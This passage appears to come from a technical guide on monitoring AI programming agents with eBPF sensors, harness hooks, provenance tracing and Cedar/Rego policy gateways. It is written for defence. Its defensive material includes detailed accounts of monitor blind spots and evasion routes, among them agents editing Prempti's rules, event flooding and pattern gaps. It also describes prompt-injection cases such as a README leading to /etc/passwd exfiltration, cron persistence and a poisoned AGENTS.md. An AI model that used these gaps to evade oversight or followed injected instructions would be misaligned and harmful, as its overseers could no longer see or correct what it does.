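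Tetragon gives each program execution its own identifier and stores the parent's identifier beside it. A monitor that used only process numbers could confuse one program with another. In a sample record from Tetragon's *Concepts*, a shell and the `curl` command it ran both have the process number 52699, apparently because the shell replaced itself with `curl` instead of starting a child.

Aqua Security's *Architecture* describes how its tool Tracee collects events from tracepoints, probes on kernel functions and traffic-control hooks, which process network packets. A user-space program then adds details such as the container's name, derives further events and looks for suspicious patterns. Tracee can also record events at LSM hooks. Aqua Security notes that these events already contain the full path of a file, so an analyst doesn't have to work out which file a file descriptor in a system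 call refers to. This helps most when one program opens a file and passes it to another through a local socket, because the second program never calls `openat` for that file.

Comparisons of these tools can be unreliable. Tetragon's default events are all about processes, but *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as often tuned more towards networking than process behaviour. The paper's description of Falco and Tracee as mainly detection tools is better supported. The Falco and Tracee sensors suit a team that wants to raise alerts, while Tetragon may suit one that expects to block actions later.

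### Prempti

The Falco team introduced Prempti, an experimental project, on 12 May 2026. It applies Falco-style rules to the tool calls of programming agents. It needs neither root nor an eBPF program because it works at the harness. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, describes what happens at each tool call:

1. A hook in the harness fires before the tool runs.
2. A small program, the interceptor, sends the event to Falco through a local socket.
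3. Falco compares the event with its rules, which can refer to the tool's name, the command, the file path and the working directory.
4. The interceptor returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If Falco denies the call, the agent also receives an explanation.

Prempti enforces these decisions by default, but Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode, which only logs them. The supplied rules cover files outside the project directory, sensitive paths, attempts to disable the agent's sandbox, common attack commands, tampering with the agent's tools, and ways to persist after the session, such as a planted git hook. Prempti supports Claude Code on Linux, macOS and Windows, and the team plans to add Codex.

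A rule that matches a command's text can depend heavily on the exact wording. One sample rule denies commands that pipe text straight into a shell, such as `curl example.com/install | sh`. Grasso's version searches for `| sh` with a space, so it would miss `|sh`. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published a longer version that catches both. Neither version catches a script that the agent saves first and then runs. Rules about Prempti's structured file tools are more dependable because the path has its own field.

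Grasso acknowledges that Prempti, like any log kept at the harness, records the tool call but not what happens afterward. Falco's kernel sensor can record that activity on Linux.

Running without root creates a second weakness. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* says that Prempti runs under the user's account and reads custom rules from the user's home directory. A script that the agent starts normally has the same permissions, so it could edit those rules or switch Prempti to monitor mode unless a sandbox prevents it. Grasso says that Prempti isn't a sandbox.

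### Testing for gaps

A sensor's documentation describes what it should record on a supported machine. To check whether it does, a team can have the agent perform harmless, recognisable actions and then search the logs for them.

| Possible gap | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel lacks a feature | Run `tetra probe` or `bpftool feature probe` on each kernel version in use, and repeat after upgrades |
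| No hook covers an operation | From the agent's shell, read a marker file, change it and connect to a test server, then look for all three events |
| A program uses another encryption library | Send the same marked request from Python, `curl` and a Go program, and count the captured copies |
| Events disappear under load | Start 10,000 short processes with numbered arguments during the heaviest build, and count the numbers in the log |
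| The harness hook has stopped | Ask for a harmless action that a rule denies, once with the service running and once with it stopped |
| A laptop has no kernel sensor | Compare the machines that ran agent sessions this week with those that sent kernel events |
| The work happens on another machine | Create a marked file through each remote tool, and search the records for its name |
| Traffic bypasses the gateway | From the agent's process tree, try a direct connection to a service behind the gateway |
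| Logs contain private data | Put a fake password in a file the agent will read, and search every log store for it |

Prempti's built-in check, `premptictl health`, passes when a synthetic event reaches Falco and receives "allow". This confirms that the pipeline works, but not that a particular rule denies anything, so the team still needs the test in the table. Falco has a similar tool, event-generator, which deliberately performs suspicious actions. It is best run from the agent's account and container, since a rule that works for an administrator's shell may not apply there.

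**Kernel support.** Tetragon's *FAQ* lists Linux 4.19 as the minimum version. Tracee needs 5.4, or 4.18 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, according to Aqua Security's *Troubleshooting*. Falco's modern eBPF driver usually needs 5.8, although some distributions have added the necessary features to older kernels. All three tools need BTF, a description of the kernel's data structures that lets one compiled eBPF program work on several kernel versions. Most systems provide it in `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux`.

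An eBPF sensor may fail to run even on a recent kernel. SUSE's eBPF product requires kernel 5.8 on ordinary Intel and AMD processors but 6.4 on 64-bit Arm, according to the company's *Compatibility* page. New Relic's eBPF agent doesn't work on kernels older or newer than its supported range, so a routine kernel upgrade could silently disable the sensor. Tetragon can't load its programs under the strictest mode of kernel lockdown, a security setting that limits what even root may do to the kernel.

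A kernel may also support recording but not blocking. AegisBPF, a small open-source monitor, can enforce rules on Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 only if the administrator enables BPF LSM at boot; otherwise it only records events. The sample output of `tetra probe` in Tetragon's documentation shows LSM support as false, so even a recent kernel may not have it switched on.

**Hook coverage.** Linux's io_uring interface lets a program queue file and network operations in shared memory without making a separate system call for each. A sensor that watches only the usual calls can miss these operations, but hooks deeper in the kernel, including many LSM hooks, still run. Ghimire and colleagues exclude attacks that stay entirely in user space. For example, if a script changes a price in memory before saving a file, a kernel sensor can record the save but not the change.

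Filters that suit a server may be wrong for an agent. Aqua Security's guide gives an example filter that ignores files under `/tmp` to reduce the number of events. Agents often put temporary scripts there, so the filter could exclude the files an analyst needs.

Falco's guide gives rough figures from users for the event rates at which Falco may lose events. Rates below about 1,000 kernel events per second per processor usually cause no trouble, but rates above 3,000 may be hard to keep up with. The guide's sample log comes from a 96-processor machine that handled about 93,500 events per second, or roughly 970 per processor, without losing any. The guide recommends taking the figures "with a grain of salt" because bursts matter as well as averages.

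Bursts are a particular problem with programming agents. An agent may wait 30 seconds for a model's reply and then start a build that launches thousands of processes. Falco's guide treats a loss of 1 to 2% on a few busy servers as acceptable, but an average loss of 1% over an hour could mean that most events from one short build were lost. An agent could also flood the buffer deliberately. Analysts should therefore compare the loss counter with the times of each agent session.

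Falco checks its counters for lost events every second and can ignore a loss, log it, raise an alert or exit. Exiting is a poor choice unless something else also stops the agent. Losing the event that records a process's start can also make Falco's tables inaccurate, so later rules about that process may fail even if the events those rules check arrive. A bigger buffer helps up to a point, and so does tracing fewer system calls. Tetragon offers an optional limit on events per second, but this also discards records and needs the same test.

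**Laptops.** Many developers run agents on macOS or Windows, where these three Linux monitors don't work directly. Tetragon can run on a Mac inside a Linux virtual machine, but it then records only what happens in that machine, which is enough if the agent runs there too. To monitor an agent that runs directly on the Mac, the team needs a product based on Endpoint Security, Apple's interface for monitoring tools. Endpoint Security can also lose events. *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, a question on Apple's developer forum, cites Apple's documentation on the sequence numbers that reveal missing events.

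**Other machines and other kernels.** Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes a pattern in which the harness sends the agent's code to an external sandbox. This protects the developer's machine, but a sensor on that machine can't observe the code running in the sandbox, so the team has to put a second sensor there or collect the provider's logs. Some container systems cause the same problem on a single machine. gVisor, for instance, handles a container's system calls in its own program, so a sensor on the host mostly records gVisor's calls instead of the agent's.

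### Private data in captured prompts

The encryption library's record of `sync.py` contains Ana Ruiz's name and email address. Prompts often hold much more, since they include the results of earlier tool calls. A team that captures every prompt may soon copy its source code, customer data and passwords into a log system open to more people than the originals are.

New Relic's *eBPF AI monitoring* is off by default, and switching it on reports only details such as the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and the response time. A second switch records full prompts and replies. The eBPF sensor doesn't mask anything in them, so customers who want to remove private data have to add a separate gateway. The sensor detects only calls to Google Gemini, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, so an agent that uses a model on the customer's own server wouldn't appear in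 these records.

Passwords also appear in command lines, so turning off prompt capture doesn't remove every secret. Tetragon can replace them with asterisks before it exports an event. In its example, a pattern for `--password` turns `--password=foo` into `--password=*****`. That pattern won't catch a token in a web address, so the team needs a pattern for each way its own tools write secrets. Prempti keeps its logs on the developer's machine unless somebody forwards them. This limits who can read them, but the agent may be able to delete the only copy.

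It seems sensible to record processes, file paths and destinations all the time, and to capture full prompts only for high-risk agents or during an investigation. Stored prompts should be deleted sooner and be accessible to fewer people than the rest of the logs. The sensor should cover only the agent's process tree, since a hook on a shared encryption library can otherwise record the developer's private traffic from other programs.

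### Minimum sensors for three kinds of agent

A programming agent on a laptop needs a hook on its tool calls and a sensor in the operating system. On Linux, the hook could be Prempti, and the sensor could be Falco's eBPF driver or Tetragon with a policy for files and connections. On a Mac or a Windows machine, an endpoint security product has to replace the eBPF sensor. The hook and the sensor should both send their logs promptly to another machine. If the team can use only the tool-call hook, it should run the agent in a sandbox that limits files and network access, because the hook doesn't show what scripts do.

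For an agent in a container, the kernel sensor should run on the host, outside the agent's control. One sensor can cover all the containers that share the host's kernel, and Tetragon adds the container and image names to each event. The team should also send outgoing requests through a gateway and block every other route. The harness's log is worth keeping, mainly to find out which request led to an action, but the kernel sensor and the gateway should still work if that log is missing or wrong.

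An agent that only calls remote services, such as one that answers support tickets, may have no shell and hardly touch local files. Monitoring it requires at least a gateway that holds the credentials and logs each request, plus the services' own audit logs. The gateway alone is not enough because one permitted request, such as "archive all closed tickets", can change thousands of records that never pass through it. A kernel sensor adds little while the agent cannot run code. If the agent later gets a shell or a code tool, monitoring it also requires the container's sensors.

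## Tracing a system action back to the request behind it

A kernel sensor can show that a process belongs to an agent, and the harness's log records the model's requests, but neither links a particular action to the request that caused it.

Suppose the agent that is fixing the login bug adds a line to the project's `Makefile`, which controls how the program is built. The developer may have asked for a new build step, or the agent may have read a README file where an attacker had hidden an instruction to add one. The kernel records the same `openat` and `write` in both cases, and the tool call in the harness's log may be identical too. The two cases differ in what the model read before it made the call.

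To explain the write, an investigator must find the model reply that led to it and then work out what in the model's input led to that reply. eBPF monitors can help a lot with finding the reply but much less with explaining it, because the model's choice left no system calls to record.

### How AgentSight joins the records

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, makes the connection from outside the agent, so the harness needs no changes. It works in four steps:

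1. Uprobes copy the prompts and replies. Models often send a reply in small pieces, which a user-space program puts back together.
2. Kernel hooks record what the agent's process tree does.
3. A correlation engine matches the replies with the kernel events as they arrive.
4. A second language model reads the matched trace and writes an assessment, with a confidence score.

The correlation engine uses three signals. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply, and whether text from the reply reappears in the system call's arguments. That text might be a file name, a web address or a command. A few lines from the login task show how the signals work:

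```
10:04:07.210  model reply  run: python3 -m pytest tests/
10:04:07.330  execve       bash -c "python3 -m pytest tests/"
                           parent: harness (4100)
10:04:09.800  openat       tests/test_login.py
                           process: python (4178)
```

All three signals link the shell to the reply. The shell is a child of the harness, it started 120 milliseconds after the reply, and its command matches the one in the reply. Only the process tree links the test file to the reply, because Python opened the file 2.6 seconds after the reply and the reply doesn't mention the file's name.

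Zheng and colleagues claim that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. If an agent works on two subtasks at once and both run `npm test` within the same half second, the process tree, the time and the text could all match either reply. They also don't explain how the engine resolves conflicts between the signals.

### What the AgentSight tests measured

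In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues told a programming agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and send the file to an outside server. The command looked like a normal build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

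This shows that the join can work on an attack that its developers built. Their other two case studies were about performance. In one, a research agent kept repeating a failed search, and in the other, six programming agents delayed each other by locking shared files. The developers don't give a detection rate for any of the three. A security team would need to know how many varied attacks the monitor catches and how often it gives a high score to an ordinary build, since many builds also download files and read system settings.

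Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead on three Claude Code tasks, running each three times with the monitor and three times without it. Understanding a repository took 3.4% longer with the monitor, writing code took 4.9% longer, and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as "less than 3%", which is true of the 2.9% average but not of two of the three tasks. They still give the "less than 3%" figure in the tool's 2026 documentation.

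The tests are reasonable evidence that the overhead is small for this kind of work, but three runs are too few to establish whether it is 2% or 5%. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, so 4.9% is roughly one second, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

### A second model reading the trace

AgentSight's second model can try to judge whether reading `/etc/passwd` makes sense in a particular build. It runs separately from the agent because the analysis takes time, so its assessment may arrive after the file has left the machine. It is therefore better suited to raising alerts than to blocking actions.

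Long traces can mislead such a model. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating attacks, reviews nearly 200 cases in which a simpler model-led investigation failed. Irrelevant events caused the model to overlook critical ones or follow the wrong branch, and it often wrote database queries that couldn't find the evidence. Merging 521 events into 37 before the model reads them probably helps, provided it doesn't remove the important event.

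A model can also miss evidence plainly in the log. In an example from *CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks, a model-based method left out that a shell had started `stty`, a program for terminal settings, even though the audit log recorded the program's name, path and arguments. This omission looks minor, but leaving out `curl` in the same way could hide data theft.

The second model is also vulnerable to any prompt injection in the trace, so analysts should check the underlying events before acting on its summary.

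### Effects that come later or outside the process tree

AgentSight's join works best when an action follows a reply quickly and the agent's own processes carry it out. *AgentLoupe* gives an example in which neither is true. An attacker gets an agent to write a script, `payload.sh`, and schedule it hourly in the crontab, the list of jobs that the system service cron runs. The agent then exits. An hour later, cron starts a shell, which runs the script and gives the attacker remote control.

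The new shell descends from cron, so it isn't in the agent's process tree. An hour is also far longer than AgentSight's longest time window, which is 500 milliseconds. The script's name could still match text in the model's reply, but the kernel filter keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, so the correlation engine never receives the shell's events. *AgentLoupe* infers this failure from AgentSight's design and leaves a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. The inference seems sound, because even if AgentSight collected more events, the time and process signals still wouldn't match.

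Ordinary work can also break the link. When an agent runs `docker run`, a background service starts the container, so the container's processes descend from that service. An agent may write a git hook, a script that git runs at a certain point, and the developer may not trigger it until the following week.

### AgentLoupe's identifiers

AgentLoupe (October 2026) gives each model interaction a number, the `chain_id`. It passes this label along as processes use the files and connections that carry effects between them.

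| Operation | What happens to the number |
| --- | --- |
| A process starts a child | The child inherits it |
| A process writes a file | The file receives the process's number |
| A process opens a file | The process receives the file's number |
| A process executes a file | The process receives the file's number |
| A process connects or sends through a socket | The socket receives the process's number |
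| A process receives from a socket | The process receives the socket's number |

Suppose the interaction that sets up the cron job has number 17. The script and the crontab both receive 17 when the agent writes them. An hour later, cron opens the crontab and receives 17 too. The shell inherits it, and AgentLoupe records the shell's connection under the same number. Software in user space can then collect every record numbered 17 without comparing times or text.

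Each new, independent prompt gets a new number, so a long session doesn't become a single chain. If the process already has a number from a file that another session wrote, AgentLoupe records a link between the old number and the new one. It also keeps older numbers from replacing newer ones and keeps numbers from spreading directly between sessions. It still logs the transfers it refuses, so an analyst can follow the connection. A policy engine could use labels like these to block actions, but AgentLoupe only records the labels.

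The developers tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the cron attack, it recorded 165 log entries over five model interactions and traced the delayed connection back to the interaction that produced the script. In the other attack, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for programming agents. A later session read the file and ran a shell command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

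AgentLoupe also passes its traces to a second model, which lists the events that support each finding. This model rated its own confidence at 0.95 for the cron attack and 0.90 for the poisoned instructions, but two cases are too few to show how often a rating of 0.95 is correct.

The developers measured the overhead over five runs of each task and ran AgentSight on the same machine:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label passing | Full AgentLoupe |
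| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure is presumably random variation, since a monitor shouldn't make compilation faster. Passing labels adds the most overhead during compilation, almost 8 percentage points, or about 1.8 seconds on a 23-second build. *AgentLoupe* describes compilation as the task that minimises this overhead, which contradicts its own figures. A team with large builds should measure the overhead on one of them before using label passing on every machine.

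The accuracy of the links is a bigger unknown. *AgentLoupe* gives no false-positive or false-negative rate for them and acknowledges that measuring either would require test cases with known chains. The cron example suggests one way false links could arise. Cron receives number 17 when it opens the crontab, so under the rules above it could pass 17 to every job it starts afterwards, including a nightly backup unrelated to the agent. AgentLoupe lets users set expiry times and ignore certain paths, but an expiry time short enough to prevent a false link to the backup might also lose the true link to a delayed attack.

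### Agent-Warden's process and file provenance

Provenance is a record of where something came from. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks it only for processes and ordinary files and doesn't read model traffic. A child process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks the files it writes, and a marked file marks any process that reads it. When a marked child exits, its parent also receives the mark, so the mark isn't lost if the child was a short-lived helper script.

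Agent-Warden's mark shows only that something may have come from a monitored agent. If one agent handles ten prompts in the same process, the mark doesn't identify which of them led to a file. Tracing an action to a request would require combining Agent-Warden with a record of model interactions.

Agent-Warden is stricter than AgentLoupe about reads. It passes on a mark only after the kernel reports that data has moved, whereas AgentLoupe passes on its number as soon as a process opens a file. But Agent-Warden's exit rule is looser, because it links a parent to its child even if the parent never uses the child's output.

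In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. The mark survived the renaming because it was attached to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, rather than the filename. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each of its two storage methods on each of two processor types. Because Cui and colleagues designed the scenario around a known chain, the result shows that the rules work repeatably, but not how accurate they are in ordinary work.

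Agent-Warden's measured overhead was 0.2 to 3.5%. This isn't comparable with AgentLoupe's figures, because the test repeated a cycle of process and file operations 1,000 times and included no model calls. Agent-Warden also records less. It doesn't follow sockets, pipes, memory-mapped files or io_uring operations, so data can pass between processes without being recorded.

Delayed effects remain a problem for both tools. Agent-Warden's file marks disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and removes the inode from its cache. AgentLoupe keeps its numbers in eBPF maps, which a restart also erases. If an agent plants a script that runs only after the next restart, an investigator will probably have to match the file with stored records by hand.

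### Dependency explosion

A monitor that follows every handoff can end up linking almost everything an agent does. Investigators call this dependency explosion, and it was a problem long before AI agents. *Backtracking Intrusions*, by King and Chen, describes a tool that starts from a suspicious file or process and reads the log backwards, adding everything that could have affected it. It discards events that came too late to matter. For example, a process that read a file at time 10 can't depend on something written to the file at time 11.

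This rule doesn't help much if many agents use the same file. Suppose a team's agents handle 20 requests in a day. For each request, an agent reads 30 files that no other request uses, then reads a shared file, `notes.md`, and adds a line to it. During request 20, the agent connects to an unfamiliar server because of a line added during request 7.

| Tracing back from the connection | Requests | Files |
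| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring the shared file | 1 | 30 |
| Following the shared file | 20 | 601 |

The trace has to follow `notes.md` to find the cause, but doing so brings in 19 earlier requests, 18 of which are irrelevant. The time rule removes none of those 18, because all 19 requests wrote to the file before request 20 read it.

A monitor could keep only the latest number on each file, as AgentLoupe's rules seem to do. The trace from request 20 would then lead to request 19. To reach request 7, the analyst would have to go back through 18, 17 and so on, which would bring most of the irrelevant requests back into the trace.

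Recording which part of a file each process reads may not help either. Lee, Zhang and Xu tried this in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* on a case where a user clicked a link in a phishing email and downloaded a backdoor. It removed no dependencies because the programs read whole files. An agent that loads all of `notes.md` into its context would cause the same problem.

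The browser in that case had 225 network connections, and only one delivered the backdoor. The closest in time was to Google, so selecting by time window would have picked the wrong one. Lee and colleagues instead divided each long-running program into units, one for each pass through its main loop, and tracked the data that moved between units. This reduced the graph from 354 links to 23.

A harness also runs in a loop, and AgentLoupe applies much the same idea by giving each prompt a new number. The numbers separate prompts less cleanly when one process handles several at once. AgentLoupe assigns the number to the thread that sends the prompt, but a harness written for Node.js may handle several conversations on one thread and leave file operations to other threads. *AgentLoupe* includes no test of how often parallel work gets the wrong number.

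The 2020 survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* concludes that algorithms applied after data collection can only reduce dependency explosion, while collecting more detailed data can address its cause. It also warns against keeping only the unusual links. The gitpwnd attack, for example, works entirely through normal git operations, which programming agents perform routinely.

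A team can avoid some of these links by giving each task a fresh working directory or container. If the 20 requests didn't share `notes.md`, the trace would stop at one request, and the poisoned line wouldn't have reached the agent through that file. When agents need shared notes, the harness can record which request added each line.

### What in the input led to the reply

Even a correct link traces a system action only to a model interaction, not to the part of the model's input that caused it. If the input included both the developer's request and the poisoned README, the change to the `Makefile` has the same number whichever of them caused it. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a design for software that runs agents and records their operations. The records connect a model call to a tool call and then to a system call, and they show where evidence is missing, but they don't attribute the model's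 choice to any part of its input.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what caused a tool call by changing the model's input. Before the call runs, AttriGuard repeats the step with the same history but weakens any instructions in the outside material, while trying to keep the facts. If the model still proposes the call, the user's request probably accounts for it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the outside material probably caused it. In the `Makefile` example, AttriGuard would repeat the step without the README's commands.

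None of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in tests with four models. Of the attacks tuned against it, 6.6% succeeded on Gemini 2.5. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens an agent uses, so a team might reserve it for risky calls. An investigator could run a similar test after an incident, but only if the team had stored the model's full input.

The method has trouble when the user has told the agent to follow outside text. If a developer asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker can add an item to the list, and He and colleagues exclude such cases. The result also concerns the source of an instruction, not the agent's motive, which is even harder to infer.

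### What each record should contain

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what the personal assistant OpenClaw leaves on disk. Its transcripts give each tool call an identifier and repeat it in the result, along with the time and sometimes the exit code of a command. The runtime log uses the same identifier, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may indicate that someone altered the transcript.

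OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an analyst who arrives two days later may be unable to make this check. It also doesn't store the complete input the model received. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same reminder request could lead the agent to create a scheduled job in one run and edit a text file in another. An analyst therefore can't rule out an action just because one expected trace is missing, and repeating the request may not reproduce the original action.

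Logs often omit the source of harmful content too. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe a research assistant that used a poisoned document from its knowledge base. The log contained the research plan and web addresses but not the function call that loaded the document. Source code analysis found 1,895 candidate calls, and using the log to narrow them down still left 1,518. Their tool, Origin, found the right call in all eight incidents studied, but it works only for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Recording each document's path as the program loads it would have made this search much easier.

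An investigator needs at least these fields:

| Record | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Model interaction | Session, run and interaction identifiers, parent interaction, model version, time, and a reference to the stored input |
| Material the model read | File path or web address, content hash, time, and the tool call that fetched it |
| Tool call | Call and interaction identifiers, tool, arguments, policy decision, any approver, result and exit code |
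| Process | Machine, process ID and start time, parent, program, arguments, account and container |
| File operation | Process, device and inode, path at that time, operation, success or failure, and content hash after a write |
| Connection | Process, destination, amount of data, gateway request identifier, and the name of the credential but not its value |
| Link between records | The two records, and the rule or signal that connected them |
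| Gaps | Lost events, truncated text, sensor restarts and expired labels |

The content hash shows whether a script changed between its creation and its execution, and the reference to the stored input keeps private prompts out of the main log.

The reason for each link is easy to leave out of the log, but it helps an analyst decide which links to trust when a trace grows too large. The analyst can give more weight to a parent-child link from the kernel than to a link based only on two events happening within 500 milliseconds of each other. If the log shows both links the same way, the analyst has to repeat the correlation to tell them apart.

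## Writing rules for single actions and API calls

Most teams that run agents have already written rules for them as instructions to the model. A policy engine can apply many of these rules, but somebody usually has to fill in missing details first.

For *ActPlane*, Zheng and colleagues collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular software repositories in May 2026 and split them into 2,116 statements. They classed 64% of the statements as policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest describe the project, for example by naming its programming language. The 1,361 policies differ in what a program would need in order to check them:

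| What the check needs | Share of policies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's reasoning or style of writing | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never modify upstream source code." |
| A record of earlier events | 16% | "Data read from .env must not reach the network." |

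Policies about file contents mostly suit a linter, a program that checks source code for style and common mistakes. The 29% of policies that concern a single event are well suited to simple rules at a hook or a gateway.

Even these policies are often incomplete. To apply the one about upstream code, an engine needs to know which directories hold that code. Excluding the 17% about reasoning and style, only 26.4% of the policies included everything a check would need, while 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project and 9.4% on the current task. Most of the complete ones were about file contents. By these figures, only about 80 of the 607 policies about events were ready to use as written.

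Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Most of the repositories were recent AI-agent projects, so instructions for an agent that handles payments or customer records could contain a different mix of statements.

### One instruction in Cedar and Rego

Suppose an online shop has a refund agent, and a manager writes, "You may refund customers up to 200 euros." Before anyone can turn this into a rule, the manager has to specify which tool issues refunds, which field holds the amount and in what unit, whether exactly 200 euros is allowed, and whether the limit applies to each refund, each customer or each day.

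Suppose the tool is `process_refund`, the field is `amount_cents`, exactly 200 euros is allowed, and the limit applies to each refund. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"payments"
)
when {
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
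  context.input.amount_cents <= 20000
};
```

The part in round brackets specifies who may do what, and where. The `when` part adds conditions on the request. The lower bound excludes negative amounts, which a badly designed payment service might treat as charges.

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches it or if no permit rule does. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A team can therefore add a forbid rule in an emergency without searching for every permit rule that might conflict with it.

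Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine that many companies use for cloud infrastructure. The same rule in Rego might be:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "refund-agent"
  input.tool == "process_refund"
  input.amount_cents > 0
  input.amount_cents <= 20000
}
```

OPA receives the request as structured data called `input`, and a rule sets `allow` to true only if every line in its braces holds. The policy author has to write the default denial, which Cedar has built in. Any one of several `allow` rules is enough to permit the request, so the author must also decide how a prohibition overrides them.

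Either language works for the refund limit, but Rego can do more than Cedar. A Rego rule can search through lists, combine data from several sources and return a structured answer, such as "ask" with a reason, while Cedar returns only allow or deny. Cedar's narrower design makes its rules easier for software to analyse, for example to find one that can never match. Rego is a sensible choice for a team that already runs OPA, and Cedar for one that wants such analysis or has reviewers who don't program.

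### Forty valid refunds

The rule permits any number of 200-euro refunds. If a prompt injection leads the agent to issue forty, the shop loses 8,000 euros without a rule violation. Neither version of the rule can prevent this, because each request is within the limit and the rule has no information about the others.

Three further checks would help:

- **Budget:** the agent's refunds may total at most 1,000 euros a day.
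- **Recipient:** the money must go back to the card that paid for the order.
- **Purpose:** the order must have an approved return, and the refund may not exceed what the shop still owes on it.

The table gives the amount paid out when the agent attempts forty refunds of 200 euros in one day. In the last column, all forty are legitimate.

| Check added to the 200-euro limit | Real returns, but an attacker's card | Customers' own cards, but no returns | Real returns and customers' own cards |
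| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €8,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Budget | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Recipient | €0 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Purpose | €8,000 | €0 | €8,000 |
| All three | €0 | €0 | €1,000 |

The budget is the only check here that delays legitimate refunds, since 35 customers have to wait or a person has to approve the excess. It is still worth having because it limits the loss when the other checks wrongly pass a refund. For instance, a fraudster might get returns approved for goods that never arrive.

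In Cedar, the three checks could go into the conditions of the original rule:

```
when {
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 20000 &&
  context.input.card_id == context.order.card_id &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= context.order.return_owed_cents &&
  context.spent_today_cents + context.input.amount_cents <= 100000
};
```

Everything under `context.input` comes from the agent, so the order data and the day's total must come from the shop's own systems. Otherwise, a misled agent could report that it had spent nothing. The total should be kept per agent account, because a per-session total would reset to zero whenever a new session began. If two refund requests arrive together, the software that keeps the total has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second, or it might check both against the same total and let both pass.

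These conditions are in the permit rule for a reason: Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate because a value is missing. If the order data failed to arrive, Cedar would skip the permit rule and deny the refund. If the team had kept the original permit rule and put the new checks in a forbid rule, Cedar would skip the forbid rule and allow the refund. A schema, which lists the fields a request must contain and their types, can prevent this by making the order data required.

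### Why remote actions need a gateway

An agent issues a refund by calling the payment service's API. The kernel on the agent's machine records the encrypted connection, but not the amount, the card or the order. Forty refunds may share one connection, and the kernel then records only one `connect` call. A kernel rule could block the payment service, but it couldn't allow a 200-euro refund and refuse a 300-euro one.

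Zheng and colleagues encountered this limit when they tested ActPlane's kernel engine on 361 workplace tasks. It failed to stop 28 of the 106 tasks that ended unsafely without it. In some of the 28, the agent had changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service. The rules covered the intended action, but the kernel hooks didn't observe the way the agent carried it out.

A gateway can look up the order and check the amount and card before it adds the payment service's key to the request. Because the agent never holds the key, it can't repeat a refused request by contacting the service directly.

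Limiting the key is also good practice. Many services issue scoped credentials, which allow only certain operations, such as creating refunds but not changing bank details. But scopes are usually broad. A service may offer one for refunds but not one for "refunds up to 200 euros on approved returns". *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise one engineering project with a credential that can read many. The service treats a request to read any of those projects as valid.

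The location of the check also matters. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a commercial product that uses OPA to limit refunds and restrict recipients. Arcjet returns its decision to the application, which then has to stop any refund that was denied. This is adequate if the agent can act only through that application, but an agent with a shell and a copy of the key could bypass the check.

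Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda put all enforcement in a proxy outside the agent's reach. The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, so an agent can't impersonate another. The owner of the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can add restrictions but can't remove any. If the shop's finance team set the limit at 200 euros, the support team could lower it to 100 for a new agent but not raise it to 300.

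The proxy can also change a request or a reply instead of refusing it. It might remove card numbers from an order before the agent receives it, which leaves less for a prompt injection to steal. To remove them, the proxy has to know which fields the reply contains. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the others, somebody would have to write and maintain a description of that structure.

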